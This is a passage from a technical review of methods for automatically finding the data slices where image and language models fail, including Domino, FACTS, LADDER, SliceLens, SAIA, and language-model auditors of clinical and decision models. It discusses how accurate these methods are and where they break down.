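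It is also unclear how much CLIP's training on captions helps it find the groups. When the researchers simulated a model's errors, CLIP beat BiT, an encoder trained without captions, by 9 percentage points. When they used models they had actually trained, they found no difference between the two on photographs. The tutorial's claim that embeddings trained with text do better by at least 9 points is therefore too broad.

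Eyuboglu and colleagues used Domino to examine how an ImageNet classifier detects cars. They report that it found sensible groups, such as car interiors, racing cars and police vehicles, but also one group whose members seemed to have nothing in common.

### What FACTS changes

*FACTS*, by Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, also uses a mixture model but gets more of the information from a classifier. It first trains a new classifier with very strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that forces the classifier to learn a simple rule. If most aeroplanes in the training set are in the sky, the simplest rule is to look for sky. This classifier depends more heavily on the spurious feature than a normal one would, so it confidently misclassifies images that break the correlation.

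FACTS then fits a separate mixture model for each class. It groups images by their CLIP embeddings and the classifier's scores for all classes, whereas Domino takes only the predicted class from the classifier.

The full set of class scores can serve as a crude detector of backgrounds, without anyone having to name the backgrounds first. Suppose water appears mostly with boats in the training set and grass mostly with birds. A bird on water then gets a high score for "boat", and a bird in another setting gets a high score for whichever class usually appears in that setting.

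Yenamandra and colleagues tested this on NICO++, using real photographs of six classes in six contexts, such as grass, rock and dim lighting. They made each class appear mostly in one context, which leaves 30 combinations of class and context that break the pattern. When the correlation was strongest, FACTS reached a precision of 0.62 on the top ten images, compared with 0.27 for Domino. The two methods tied at 1.0 on Waterbirds and at 0.9 on CelebA.

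The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed on that version of NICO++.

| Information used to form the groups | Precision on the top ten |
| --- | --- |
| Predicted class | 0.26 |
| CLIP | 0.38 |
| CLIP and predicted class | 0.38 |
| All class scores | 0.58 |
| CLIP and all class scores | 0.62 |

Adding the class scores to CLIP raised precision by 0.24, while adding CLIP to the class scores raised it by only 0.04. On this task, most of the information that distinguished combinations came from the classifier.

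A drawback is that FACTS examines a different classifier from the one the developer intends to use. Ghosh and colleagues criticise the method for departing from standard training. A slice that FACTS reports may be one where only the exaggerated classifier fails, so the developer still has to measure the real model's accuracy on it.

FACTS also assumes that each image has at most one spurious attribute. An image of a bird on water in dim light has two, and its scores would mix the effects of both. Every NICO++ slice pairs a known class with a single context, so the benchmark does not test whether FACTS can find a failure that depends on two contexts at once or on how they are arranged.

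### Did LADDER's embedding see the two boxes?

LADDER uses similarity to retrieve sentences and, at the end, to test each hypothesis. In that test, Ghosh and colleagues treat low similarity as a sign that the property is absent.

This avoids the need for negated sentences, but an image can score low for other reasons. A blurred photograph may fit every sentence poorly, and classifiers often fail on blurred photographs. LADDER might then report that the classifier depends on boats, or on whatever other property it tested. Repeating the test with sentences about something irrelevant would reveal this problem, because the low-scoring images would have a high error rate in that test too.

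LADDER succeeded with the yellow and red boxes, but the captions had already stated where the boxes were, so this success may not show that it can handle spatial relations.

Even a poor retrieval step could have passed on this information. Suppose the two classes were equally large, the yellow box was on the left in 95% of the images in one class and half of those in the other, and every caption gave the positions of the boxes. Then about 145 of 200 randomly drawn captions would put the yellow box on the left, a pattern a language model could easily detect. Ghosh and colleagues credit the finding to the language model's analysis of the text, which fits this explanation.

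The last step is harder without an embedding that distinguishes the arrangements. Say the classifier gets 5% of the images wrong with the yellow box on the left and 60% with it on the right, and there are equally many of each. The class then has an error rate of 32.5%. If both arrangements get the same similarity scores, the images below any threshold contain the same even mixture, so their error rate is also 32.5%. LADDER requires an error rate 10 points above that of the class, so it would reject the correct hypothesis.

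A fairer test of the embedding would skip the captions, give LADDER the correct hypothesis, and measure how well the similarity scores separate the two arrangements.

### Does SliceLens remove the limit?

*SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the similarity check with a yes-or-no question. It can audit object detectors, which have to locate every bicycle or face in a picture. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, generates hypotheses such as "bicycle obscured by a person", partly from general knowledge and partly from descriptions of a sample of the images. A smaller model that accepts pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then receives the image, the coordinates of a region where the detector may have failed, and the hypothesis, and is prompted to answer whether the region matches. SliceLens uses the probability of "yes", relative to "no", as its confidence that the region matches.

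The coordinates partly solve the binding problem. If the region contains a bicycle, the model doesn't have to identify which of several objects the description is about. The model also processes the image and the sentence together, whereas CLIP compresses each into a vector before comparing them.

SliceLens accepts a hypothesis if the detector's error rate rises with confidence that an image matches the hypothesis. In Zhang and colleagues' example, errors became more common with higher confidence in "bicycle obscured by a person" but not in "bicycle at night", so SliceLens kept only the first. This rule improved F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by an average of 3.7% compared with a simple cut-off on the error rate.

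To test the method, the team spent 1,500 person-hours building FeSD, a benchmark of 42 error slices from real detection and segmentation errors in about 12,000 images. On the detection slices, SliceLens reached a precision of 0.73 in its top ten results, compared with 0.31 for HiBug and 0.28 for FACTS.

The size of that lead probably depends partly on which methods were compared. Both of the other methods were designed for whole images, so Zhang and colleagues had to adapt them. They did not include HiBug2 in this comparison, although they describe it as already tagging individual objects.

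The lead was also not largest on the failures where relations matter most. SliceLens scored 0.70 on failures caused by an object's surroundings, such as one object hiding another, and 0.76 on failures caused by the object's own appearance, such as an unusual viewpoint. HiBug scored 0.19 on appearance failures, so it must have averaged more than 0.31 on the rest. Much of the improvement may therefore come from looking at the right region, and a smaller part from handling relations better.

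One experiment isolates the effect of judging individual regions instead of whole images. For the slice "faces partially hidden by objects", the model's precision was 0.80 with regions and 0.60 with whole images. This suggests that using regions helps, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single slice and a difference of two correct results out of ten.

The evidence is stronger for writing hypotheses as whole phrases. SliceLens produced 102 hypotheses, of which 74% matched a true detection slice, and together they covered 90% of the true slices. HiBug covered only 57% of the slices with 38,639 combinations of up to three tags, and 54% of the combinations matched. Readers can't tell from the tags "bicycle", "person" and "obscured" whether the person or the bicycle is in front. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches and had also helped write SliceLens's hypotheses, so it may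 have favoured descriptions like its own.

SliceLens has a smaller advantage on the older benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues report the following precision on the top ten images. ViG-FACTS is a later extension of FACTS, and the percentages are the correlation strengths in NICO++.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++, 75% | NICO++, 90% | NICO++, 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
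| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ViG-FACTS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| SliceLens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

SliceLens's instructions included hints about two of these datasets. The NICO++ instructions named all six contexts, and the Waterbirds instructions explained that the dataset's makers had moved the birds onto different backgrounds. A developer investigating an unfamiliar failure could not provide such a list.

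One experiment suggests that the slices can help repair a detector. The team retrained one with extra weight on images that probably showed a bicycle partly hidden by a person. Its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on pictures of bicycles raised it to 28.6. The two retraining runs used different methods, so the slice may not account for all of the 5-point difference.

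None of these results shows whether SliceLens can tell "bicycle obscured by a person" from "person obscured by a bicycle". There is some reason to doubt that it can. SliceLens's checker is an older model from the same family as Qwen3-VL-8B and of similar size. On the UniHall benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated about twice as often on questions about relations as on questions about whether an object was present.

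An auditor could test this by asking the model about both the hypothesis and its reverse for every region. If the model outputs "yes" to both on most regions, it has probably detected the bicycle and the person without determining which is in front.

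## Do language models propose only the failures they expect?

Even a good final check can only test hypotheses that an earlier step has proposed. LADDER and SliceLens use a language model to propose them, while HiBug and HiBug2 use one to list attributes. These language models learned from text in which people presumably blame image classifier failures on much the same things, such as background, colour, weather and gender. The language models will tend to name these first, whatever the audited model does. Statisticians call this kind of starting expectation a prior.

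A prior is often right, because many classifiers do depend on the background, but it is a problem when the true cause is unusual. If a language model that has seen no data names the true cause in one of every 1,000 proposals, it has about a 10% chance of naming it in 100 proposals. The chance is probably lower in practice, because long lists from one model tend to contain repeats. If relevant images raise the rate to one in 20, the chance in 100 proposals is over 99%. The data a language model receives before making proposals can therefore greatly affect whether it names the true cause, although no amount of data helps with a failure that has no name.

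### Attribute lists with and without images

HiBug comes closest to proposing failures without data. According to Chen and colleagues, methods like it ask a language model a generic question, such as "Give me some attributes related to humans". For a model that locates people's joints in pictures, HiBug listed ten attributes: hair colour, eye colour, clothing, facial expression, height, posture, age, accessories, skin tone and surroundings. The list is a reasonable description of a person, but eye colour seems unlikely to affect where the model places joints.

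HiBug2 changes the procedure in three ways. It looks for attributes under three headings (the main object, the background and the image as a whole), which the team chose after interviewing engineers and analysing common errors. It shows GPT pairs of images from the dataset and asks how they differ. It also asks questions about the task, such as what could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. For the same joint-locating task, the resulting list has more than thirty attributes, including whether the arms cross, whether the person is standing on one leg, which limbs are visible and whether the background is a similar colour to the person.

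Chen and colleagues complain that such lists neglect the background. That is slightly too strong for HiBug, whose list includes "surroundings", with tags such as "field" and "kitchen", but has nothing on lighting, sharpness or clutter. The new list also led to at least one finding that few people would have predicted. BLIP, used as a classifier, tends to mistake black bears for sloth bears in pictures that contain a man-made object, such as the iron fence of a zoo.

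To see whether the wider list helps in practice, Chen and colleagues used each method's error slices to choose extra training images. The table shows the models' scores afterwards, averaged over five runs. (The three columns use different measures, so only comparisons within a column make sense.)

| Extra images chosen by | Classification | Joint location | Object detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
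| No extra images | 0.780 | 0.822 | 0.651 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.655 |
| HiBug | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.673 |
| HiBug2 | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.683 |

HiBug2 leads on every task, but only by 0.007 to 0.010. On joint location, HiBug hardly beats random choice, which fits the criticism that hair and eye colour have little to do with the task.

No experiment separates the effect of the image pairs from that of the headings and the task questions, which are based on what engineers expect. The pairs also show GPT only what varies in the dataset, not what the audited model gets wrong.

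Another experiment suggests that the prior contains real knowledge. Chen and colleagues gave GPT the list of attributes and asked it to guess which combinations would cause errors, without telling it anything about the audited model. Performance on the guessed slices was 18.4% lower than overall for bear classification, 27.2% lower for joint location and 18.0% lower for object detection. A second method, which took slices where the model had already failed and swapped one tag for a similar one, found drops of 7.6%, 34.5% and 64.6%. Guessing from general knowledge therefore found the larger drop for bear classification, but starting from the model's known failures worked better for the other two tasks, especially object detection.

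### An agent that runs its own experiments

An auditor can also choose what data to collect. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to investigate which attributes raise or lower an image model's score for an object. The agent writes short programs that can fetch the ImageNet photographs with the highest scores, generate images from text, edit existing images and summarise what a set of images has in common. For example, it can change the colour of a suit and check whether the score for "suit" falls.

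Once the agent reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for 20 new images of the object, ten with the supposed attribute and ten without it. An image generator turns the prompts into pictures, and the audited model scores them. If the average scores of the two groups differ enough, the investigation ends. Otherwise the agent receives the pictures and scores, revises its hypotheses and starts another round. In one case, the agent had concluded that a model gave teddy bears higher scores in educational settings. The scores depended more on whether a child was interacting with the bear, so the agent narrowed its hypothesis.

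SAIA runs for at most ten rounds and then reports the hypothesis that best matched the audited model's behaviour. Most runs needed two to four rounds.

To test the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 models with planted reliances. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for one attribute. If O(x) is the detector's score for an image x that contains the object, the combined score is

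score(x) = O(x) when the attribute is present

score(x) = (1 − α) × O(x) when it is absent

A higher α means stronger reliance. (The paper describes α itself as the multiplier in places, but in its experiments 0.9 is stronger than 0.5, which fits the version above.) A bird detector that relies on beaches, for instance, gives a bird on a beach its full score and a bird in a forest a reduced one.

The planted reliances fall into 18 types: five colours, two materials, six settings, one for the state of the object (such as a kite in flight) and four for the age or gender of a person with the object. Li and colleagues made thirty of the models deliberately unnatural by reversing a familiar association, so that an apron detector responds more strongly to aprons on men and a glasses detector responds more strongly to glasses on young people.

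They tested SAIA's description by generating another 20 images and counting how often it correctly predicted a high or low score. The share of correct predictions rose over the rounds and approached the level reached with the true description. SAIA's description also did better than three alternatives: a description based only on the highest-scoring photographs, an agent without self-evaluation, and the best of ten such agents. The improvement was smaller when GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the planted reliance. For strong reliances, it preferred SAIA's description to a rival's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

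Li and colleagues plot the results for each type of reliance but don't give the numbers. Scores rose for gender, age, colour, state and setting, whether the reliance was stronger or weaker. Weaker reliances started from lower scores and needed more rounds.

### Were the unnatural reliances harder to find?

SAIA's descriptions of the unnatural models predicted scores less accurately than its descriptions of models with the usual age and gender associations, although further rounds improved both. Li and colleagues think the language model's priors are the likely cause. These priors may narrow the hypotheses the model considers and lead to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes.

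The image generator may account for part of the gap. The prompt "a person wearing a tie" almost always produces a picture of a man. If a tie detector responds more strongly to women, these pictures will not reveal it. Li and colleagues tested a related case, a tie detector that relied on men. They replaced "a person" with "a man" or "a woman" in the prompts at different rates. SAIA found the reliance at every rate but needed more rounds when the pictures showed mostly men. An agent with no prior would also have been slower in that case, because it would have seen few women to compare with the men.

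The planted reliances are also unnatural only in their direction, such as which gender scores higher. Gender and age are among the first things anyone would check, and an agent that compares men with women will notice a difference either way. SAIA's instructions list race, gender and age as examples of possible biases, along with setting and technical factors such as lighting. Their example answers describe a classifier that prefers white dogs and one that prefers surfboards on a beach. By the lists in the paper's appendix, about nine in ten of the planted reliances involve colour, setting, gender or age. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether an agent can investigate familiar categories, but not of whether it would think of unfamiliar ones.

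Li and colleagues also measured how varied SAIA's hypotheses were. The average similarity between hypotheses about the same model was 0.073, compared with 0.094 between the true descriptions of all 130 models. Li and colleagues conclude that SAIA explores widely. But this measure compares sentences, so hypotheses about five different colours could look varied even though they are all about colour.

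SAIA's findings in ordinary models are mostly unsurprising too. CLIP's score for "teacher" depends on a classroom background, and its score for "scientist" depends on a traditional laboratory. YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Most people could have guessed these reliances, though Li and colleagues say that nobody had documented them before, which may well be true. YOLOv8's preference for cyclists seen from behind or at 45 degrees is less obvious.

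These effects all had the same direction in real photographs as in generated images, but their sizes changed. The gap in CLIP's score for "teacher" fell from 0.05 in generated images to 0.02 in real ones, while the gap in YOLOv8's score for pedestrians grew from 0.21 to 0.42.

### How a test can confirm the wrong cause

In SAIA, a language model writes the test prompts from the current hypothesis. An attribute that nobody has proposed never gets a test of its own and varies only by accident. If it varies along with the proposed attribute, the test can support the wrong explanation.

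Take the teddy bears again. Let b₁ be the share of pictures of educational settings that show a child with the bear, b₀ the share of the other pictures that do, and Δ the difference a child makes to the score. If the setting itself has no effect, the test still shows a gap of

gap = (b₁ − b₀) × Δ

With hypothetical values of 90% and 30%, the false hypothesis produces 60% of the gap that the true one could. Whether the agent detects the error depends on the threshold. SAIA did detect it in its own teddy bear case, but it might have stopped investigating there with a more lenient threshold.

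A test can also pass because the hypothesis is half right. Li and colleagues built five models that need two attributes together and five that respond to either of two. SAIA identified both attributes in four of the five models that need both, but in only one of the five that accept either. In three of those five it identified neither. One responds to benches that are wooden or on a beach. If an agent proposes "wooden", the prompts for low scores might describe metal benches in streets and parks. Those benches would score low, the test would pass, and no picture would show a metal bench on a beach. Li and colleagues likewise suspect that the search tends to end once the agent has found one attribute. (In its actual run on this model, SAIA settled on traditional park benches in natural settings.)

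The instructions for the test images let other features vary within each group, so an unexpected cause has some chance of appearing. But with ten images per group, a feature that appears only once or twice is unlikely to stand out. An auditor could reserve some of its test images to vary features the hypothesis does not mention, such as the beach in the bench example.

### An audit of 32 clinical models

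Newer language models are much better at running experiments. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), Liu and Yang tested GPT-6 Astra on models that predict death or disability after a stroke. They trained eight models on records from the International Stroke Trial and made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32. GPT-6 Astra could not see inside a model, but it could write code to get the model's predictions for any invented patient.

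Liu and Yang planted 24 flaws in the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. In some copies of the model they lowered the log-odds by 1.0 for a subgroup of patients, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%. In others they reversed the effect of an established risk factor, or added an abrupt step at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three failed runs all involved the same flaw, a reversed effect of visuospatial disorder, which was the smallest of the reversals.

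The prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it defined a "problem" as exactly these three kinds of defect. Liu and Yang acknowledge that the study does not show what the auditor would find if it were not told which kinds of flaw to look for. A script they wrote to search for the same three kinds found all 24.

The result for reversed effects shows how a prior can help an audit. An auditor must know that stroke patients' risk rises with age to recognise that a model wrongly treats old age as protective. GPT-6 Astra had learned this in training, while the script needed a list of established risk factors.

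The auditor also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described a real effect that was too small to pass; the minimum for a jump or a subgroup's departure was 0.25 in log-odds. Another 12% of the failures described something that held for at least 5% of patients, but not on average. The remaining 164 reports, 15% of those checked, described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

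An expectation that something must be wrong may have contributed. The prompt allowed an empty list, but 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw reported at least one problem. On models with a planted flaw, that flaw came first in the list in 68 of the 69 runs that found it, so a developer could start at the top of the list. However, on models without a planted flaw, the first problem passed the check in only 6 runs.

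Liu and Yang also asked for relationships that would surprise a doctor. For comparison, they ran a regression scan, an ordinary statistical search for the strongest associations in the training data. Then they tested which relationships held in patients who joined the trial later.

| Source | Held as proposed | Held after a check on the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
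| Regression scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Random pairs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The first column favors the scan over GPT-6 Astra, because the scan listed only its strongest candidates. After the check on the training data, the two did about equally well. When Liu and Yang counted each relationship once per outcome, 19 of GPT-6 Astra's proposals survived, and the scan had also found 16 of them. Asking explicitly for unexpected relationships produced a median of 58 per run, but most of them reflected noise that the audited models had learned. GPT-6 Astra's own estimates only weakly predicted which relationships would hold.

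### Suggestions from thirty applications

An auditor can suggest many possible failures from a small sample of inputs, and a statistical test can then select among them. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Biases in the Blind Spot* with seven language models deciding on job applications, loans and university places. For each task, another language model read 30 applications without seeing the audited models' decisions and suggested attributes that might affect the outcome. It also wrote instructions for making two versions of an application, one that emphasised the attribute and one without it. Each audited model then decided on both versions of up to 2,500 applications per attribute.

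The test counts the pairs in which the decision changed. If the attribute has no effect, about as many pairs should change in one direction as in the other. Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for unstated influences on the models' decisions, so they dropped any attribute that appeared among a model's stated reasons in more than 30% of the changed pairs.

They found several biases that earlier manual studies had not covered, including ones related to Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formality of writing. They also found known biases, such as those related to gender, race and religion. On the hiring task, 13 suggestions proved significant for at least one model. Twelve concerned gender or race, often because the language model had proposed several ways to test the same thing, and the other concerned Spanish fluency. This list leaves out the suggestions that didn't prove significant,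 so it doesn't show how varied the full set was.

The direction of a suggestion mattered little. Several suggestions were labeled "Favors Male", but the models preferred the female version. Gemma 3 27B, for example, accepted it 5 percentage points more often. Because the test is sensitive to differences in both directions, it could still find a difference when a suggestion predicted the wrong direction, as long as the suggestion named the right attribute.

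Arcuschin and colleagues divide the permitted error rate by the number of attributes under test, which guards against chance findings when the list is long. At an overall rate of 5%, each test must reach a significance level of 0.25% with 20 attributes and 0.025% with 200. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting an effect takes only about 36% more data per attribute for 200 attributes than for 20. The auditor must also run ten times as many tests, so computation limits the length of the list more than the statistical correction does.

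Some of the findings may be weaker than they look. Only 67% of the detected biases have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, which is odd for results that passed a stricter test. The intervals may not account for the pairing between the two versions of each application. The experiment also had no control in which the language model made suggestions without reading any applications, so it is unclear how much the 30 applications contributed. English proficiency and Spanish fluency are new findings, but they are closely related to ethnicity, a familiar category. The formality of the writing is perhaps the best evidence that the applications led the language model to an unfamiliar category.

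### Rewarding an auditor for new kinds of failure

An auditor that learns from the audited model's mistakes can change its proposals as it goes. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained a small model to ask questions about photographs that another model would answer wrongly. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward. In simplified form, leaving out two scaling factors, the reward for a question is

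reward = (d₁ + d₂) × V × (1 − C) − (1 − V)

V is 1 if the question is valid, and C is 1 if the audited model answers it correctly; both are otherwise 0. The first term is therefore positive only when the model answers a valid question incorrectly. d₁ is larger when the question differs in meaning from earlier successful questions about the same photograph, and d₂ is larger when its opening words are rare.

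The two novelty terms made a large difference. A language model sorted the questions by the skills needed to answer them, which gives a rough count of the areas the search covered.

| Training of the questioning model | Questions answered wrongly | Skills covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.2% | 109 |
| Reward for errors only | 66.7% | 108 |
| Errors and new meanings | 56.5% | 118 |
| Errors, new meanings and new openings | 47.6% | 126 |
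| Known failures first, then the full reward | 50.7% | 109 |

When the questioning model was rewarded only for finding errors, it settled on a few question templates that reliably caused mistakes. It found many errors but covered no more skills than before training. Feedback from the audited model seems to replace one narrow set of proposals with another unless the auditor is also rewarded for variety.

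The last row is the most relevant to priors. Jain and colleagues first trained the questioning model on benchmarks of known failures, then applied the full reward. This model caused slightly more errors than the one that started without those examples, but the number of skills fell back to 109.

Questioning models trained with the full reward covered 11 skills that no other method did, such as detecting damage and judging whether connectors are joined. The audited model failed on about half of these questions. The questioning models missed six skills that other methods covered, including cloud detection and reading waveforms. Some areas, such as recognising identities and anomalies, came up only late in training, when easier targets had become less rewarding.

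Jain and colleagues compared their reinforcement learning method with expert iteration, which repeatedly trains the questioning model on its own successful questions. Across six pairs of questioning and audited models, reinforcement learning caused more errors in all six but covered more skills in only three. The skill count is also uncertain because a language model names the skills, and it could put an unfamiliar failure under the nearest familiar label.

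*VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler loop that doesn't require training the auditor. The goal was to improve a vision-language model small enough to run on a phone. A much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote questions for the small model, graded its answers and kept a catalogue of its weaknesses. After each round, the larger model grouped the new failures and rewrote the catalogue, which then guided the next questions. The loop took more images from sources on which the small model often failed, but continued to explore the other sources.

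People supplied the first entries in the catalogue, based on the small model's known errors and the typical faults of models its size. Over the rounds, the loop rewrote all of those entries and added categories they didn't cover, including hallucination, refusals and gibberish arithmetic. Most of the new entries received the highest severity rating, though the larger model assigned the ratings itself.

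This shows that the loop could find failures outside its starting list, but not that it could find failures the larger model didn't already expect. Hallucination and refusal are among the best-known faults of language models, and Qwen3.6-27B might well have named them without seeing any answers. Gibberish arithmetic is a more specific failure, which the model probably found by reading the answers.

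Another approach is to tell the auditor what it has already covered. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, group the test questions used so far by topic, show a language model one example from each group and ask for a question on a different topic. This should reduce repetition, but the next topic still comes from the same language model. (Bringing in a second language model may help less than one would hope if both have learned similar priors.)

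### Discovery or recall?

Waterbirds has been public since 2019, and many papers explain which failures to expect on it and on CelebA. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost certainly trained on some of those explanations. When LADDER or SliceLens uses one of these models to propose hypotheses for the same datasets, a correct answer might come from the captions, from general knowledge about classifiers, or from published explanations in the training data. For SliceLens on Waterbirds, the source is hardly in doubt, because its instructions mentioned the moved backgrounds.

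Domino and FACTS do just as well on Waterbirds without using a language model to form their groups, so a high score there doesn't require recall. But a method that does use a language model could still owe its high score to recall.

One way to estimate the effect is to run the proposal step without any captions or images. Let g be the share of runs that name the right attribute without data, and s the share that do so with data. The improvement, relative to the largest improvement possible, is

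(s − g) / (1 − g)

If s is 95% and g is 90%, the data provided half of the possible improvement. If g is only 10%, they provided about 94% of it, even though the headline score could be the same. This fraction doesn't separate memory of a particular dataset from general knowledge, but replacing names such as "waterbird" with neutral labels would help distinguish them.

Planting new flaws at random is safer still. The International Stroke Trial is public and researchers have analysed it extensively, so GPT-6 Astra may have known some of its results. Liu and Yang point out that this prior knowledge matters more for the relationships the model proposed than for the flaws, which a program drew at random.

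A similar test would work on Waterbirds. Researchers could split both kinds of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds in the training set, then slightly blur most of the waterbird pictures and keep most of the landbird pictures sharp. A classifier trained on these pictures might rely on the blur but would have little reason to rely on the background. If an auditor still reported, without support from the error rates, that the classifier fails on waterbirds on land, the report would probably have come from memory.

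## Can an auditor find errors that it shares with the audited model?

An auditor can miss a failure because it makes the same mistake as the audited model, even if it has no fixed assumptions about which failures are likely. For example, an image classifier and the captioner that describes the pictures might both be unable to tell whether a dog faces left or right. The harm depends mainly on whether the auditor has trusted labels. If the labels already show which answers are wrong, the auditor only has to describe what those answers have in common. Otherwise, it must first detect that an answer is wrong.

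### The same mistake, with and without labels

In the earlier example of a gull among bamboo, the classifier labels the gull a landbird and the captioner generates "a songbird on a branch in a bamboo forest".

When labels are available, the picture still goes into the group of errors because its label is "waterbird". The caption misidentifies the bird but correctly mentions the bamboo, so B2T could still find the keyword "bamboo". Even "songbird" would be useful, since it hints at what the classifier mistakes these gulls for.

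Without labels, an auditor might give the caption to a language model and ask whether "landbird" is the right answer. The caption supports the classifier's answer, so the auditor would count the picture as a success.

Shared errors can even make the worst slice look like the best one. Let e be the true error rate on a slice, d the share of those errors that the auditor recognises, and a the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. Then

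flagged rate = d × e + a × (1 − e)

In this invented example, a is 5% everywhere, but the auditor shares most of the audited model's errors on one slice.

| Images | True error rate | Errors recognised | Flagged rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slice with shared errors | 40% | 10% | 7.0% |
| All other images | 10% | 80% | 12.5% |

An auditor without labels would conclude that the audited model does unusually well on the slice, and more images would only make the auditor more confident. With labels, it would start from the true rates of 40% and 10%.

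### Two images with the same vector

Labels don't help an auditor that can't distinguish the images the model gets wrong from those it gets right. The clearest case is an auditor that receives only an encoder's vector for each image.

ClipCap, B2T's default captioner, works this way. As Mokady, Hertz and Bermano (2021), in *ClipCap*, explain, the CLIP encoder turns an image x into a vector, and a small network F turns that vector into a short sequence of vectors in the format that GPT-2, a language model, uses for words:

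prefix = F(CLIP(x))

GPT-2 then continues from this prefix, one word at a time. The image influences the caption only through the prefix. If CLIP(x₁) = CLIP(x₂), the two images get the same prefix, and any given caption is equally probable for both. The captions will be identical if GPT-2 always picks the most probable next word, and can differ only by chance if it samples words at random. A better language model, a longer caption or a different prompt would not change this.

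Suppose a set of dog pictures consists of mirrored pairs, CLIP gives both pictures in each pair the same vector, and the audited model fails whenever the dog faces right. The labels correctly separate the successes from the failures, but both groups get the same captions. If the scorer also gives the paired pictures the same vector, B2T's CLIP score is zero for every word, including "right".

In this example, the audited model must use a different encoder from the auditor's, because it treats the two pictures differently. If both used the same encoder, the audited model would give the same answer to both pictures in a pair and get one of them wrong. An auditor with labels would know which answer was wrong but couldn't describe how the pictures differ. Without labels, the auditor would have no sign of an error.

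The argument applies only to information that passes through the encoder. An auditor that also receives the file's metadata, or a note from the photographer, may be able to tell the images apart.

### When the vectors are close but not equal

In practice, two different photographs will hardly ever have exactly the same vector. For vectors of length 1, the distance between them is

distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity)

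At a cosine similarity of 0.95, the distance is 0.32 and the angle is about 18 degrees, which leaves a later model some room to detect the difference. At 0.99, the angle is still 8 degrees.

Comparing many images can also reveal a small difference. If right-facing dogs shift some measurement of the vector by a tenth of its standard deviation, a comparison of about 1,600 images per group has an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level. If the vectors are equal, no number of images will reveal a difference. But detecting a shift doesn't describe it, and a captioner that handles one image at a time may never mention a difference this faint.

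*On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) argues that CLIP's poor scores in matching images to texts mostly reflect the information that a simple comparison of vectors can reach. A language model connected to the same encoder can extract more, so a poor score need not mean that CLIP has lost the information. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) supports this. It argues that cosine similarity can't properly represent binding, position or negation, but it builds a better score from CLIP's own vectors for single words and image patches.

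The captioner ClipCap receives one vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA receives one for each patch. Two images with nearly the same overall vector may have clearly different patch vectors, so LLaVA might describe a difference that ClipCap can't.

The step that converts image vectors for the language model can also lose information. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) measured how well LLaVA's image vectors retrieved related pictures from CUB, the source of the bird images in Waterbirds. All four reported scores were lower after the conversion. A later step may make a faint difference easier to use, but it can't restore a difference that an earlier step removed.

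### CLIP's double role in B2T

B2T uses labels to identify the images the classifier got wrong. But it relies on CLIP twice, once inside ClipCap to write the captions and once to score the keywords.

The captioning and scoring steps appear to use different versions of CLIP. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* lists ViT-L/14 as the scorer in its appendix. Kim and colleagues generated the captions with a ClipCap model trained on Conceptual Captions, about three million captioned web images. The instructions in ClipCap's official implementation use a smaller version, ViT-B/32, for that dataset. Two images with the same vector in one version could therefore have different vectors in the other. However, the versions probably share many weaknesses, because OpenAI trained both in the same way on the same data.

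A better scorer can't recover keywords that the captioner misses. B2T scores only words in the captions, so its second use of CLIP can remove keywords but not add them.

Kim and colleagues tested the scorer by replacing it with three other models. OpenCLIP has the same design as CLIP but was trained on different data (LAION-2B), while BLIP and BLIP-2 have different designs. The table shows the score each model gave to eight keywords.

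| Class | Keyword | CLIP | BLIP | BLIP-2 | OpenCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blond | man | 1.06 | 1.19 | 4.04 | 2.23 |
| Blond | player | 0.35 | 0.74 | 2.67 | 1.30 |
| Blond | face | −0.28 | 0.49 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Blond | actress | −1.63 | −1.68 | −4.25 | −2.48 |
| Waterbird | bamboo forest | 3.61 | 5.22 | 9.85 | 4.68 |
| Waterbird | woods | 2.24 | 3.47 | 7.08 | 4.43 |
| Waterbird | bird | −0.09 | −0.03 | −0.70 | 0.67 |
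| Waterbird | pond | −0.27 | −0.92 | −1.69 | −0.63 |

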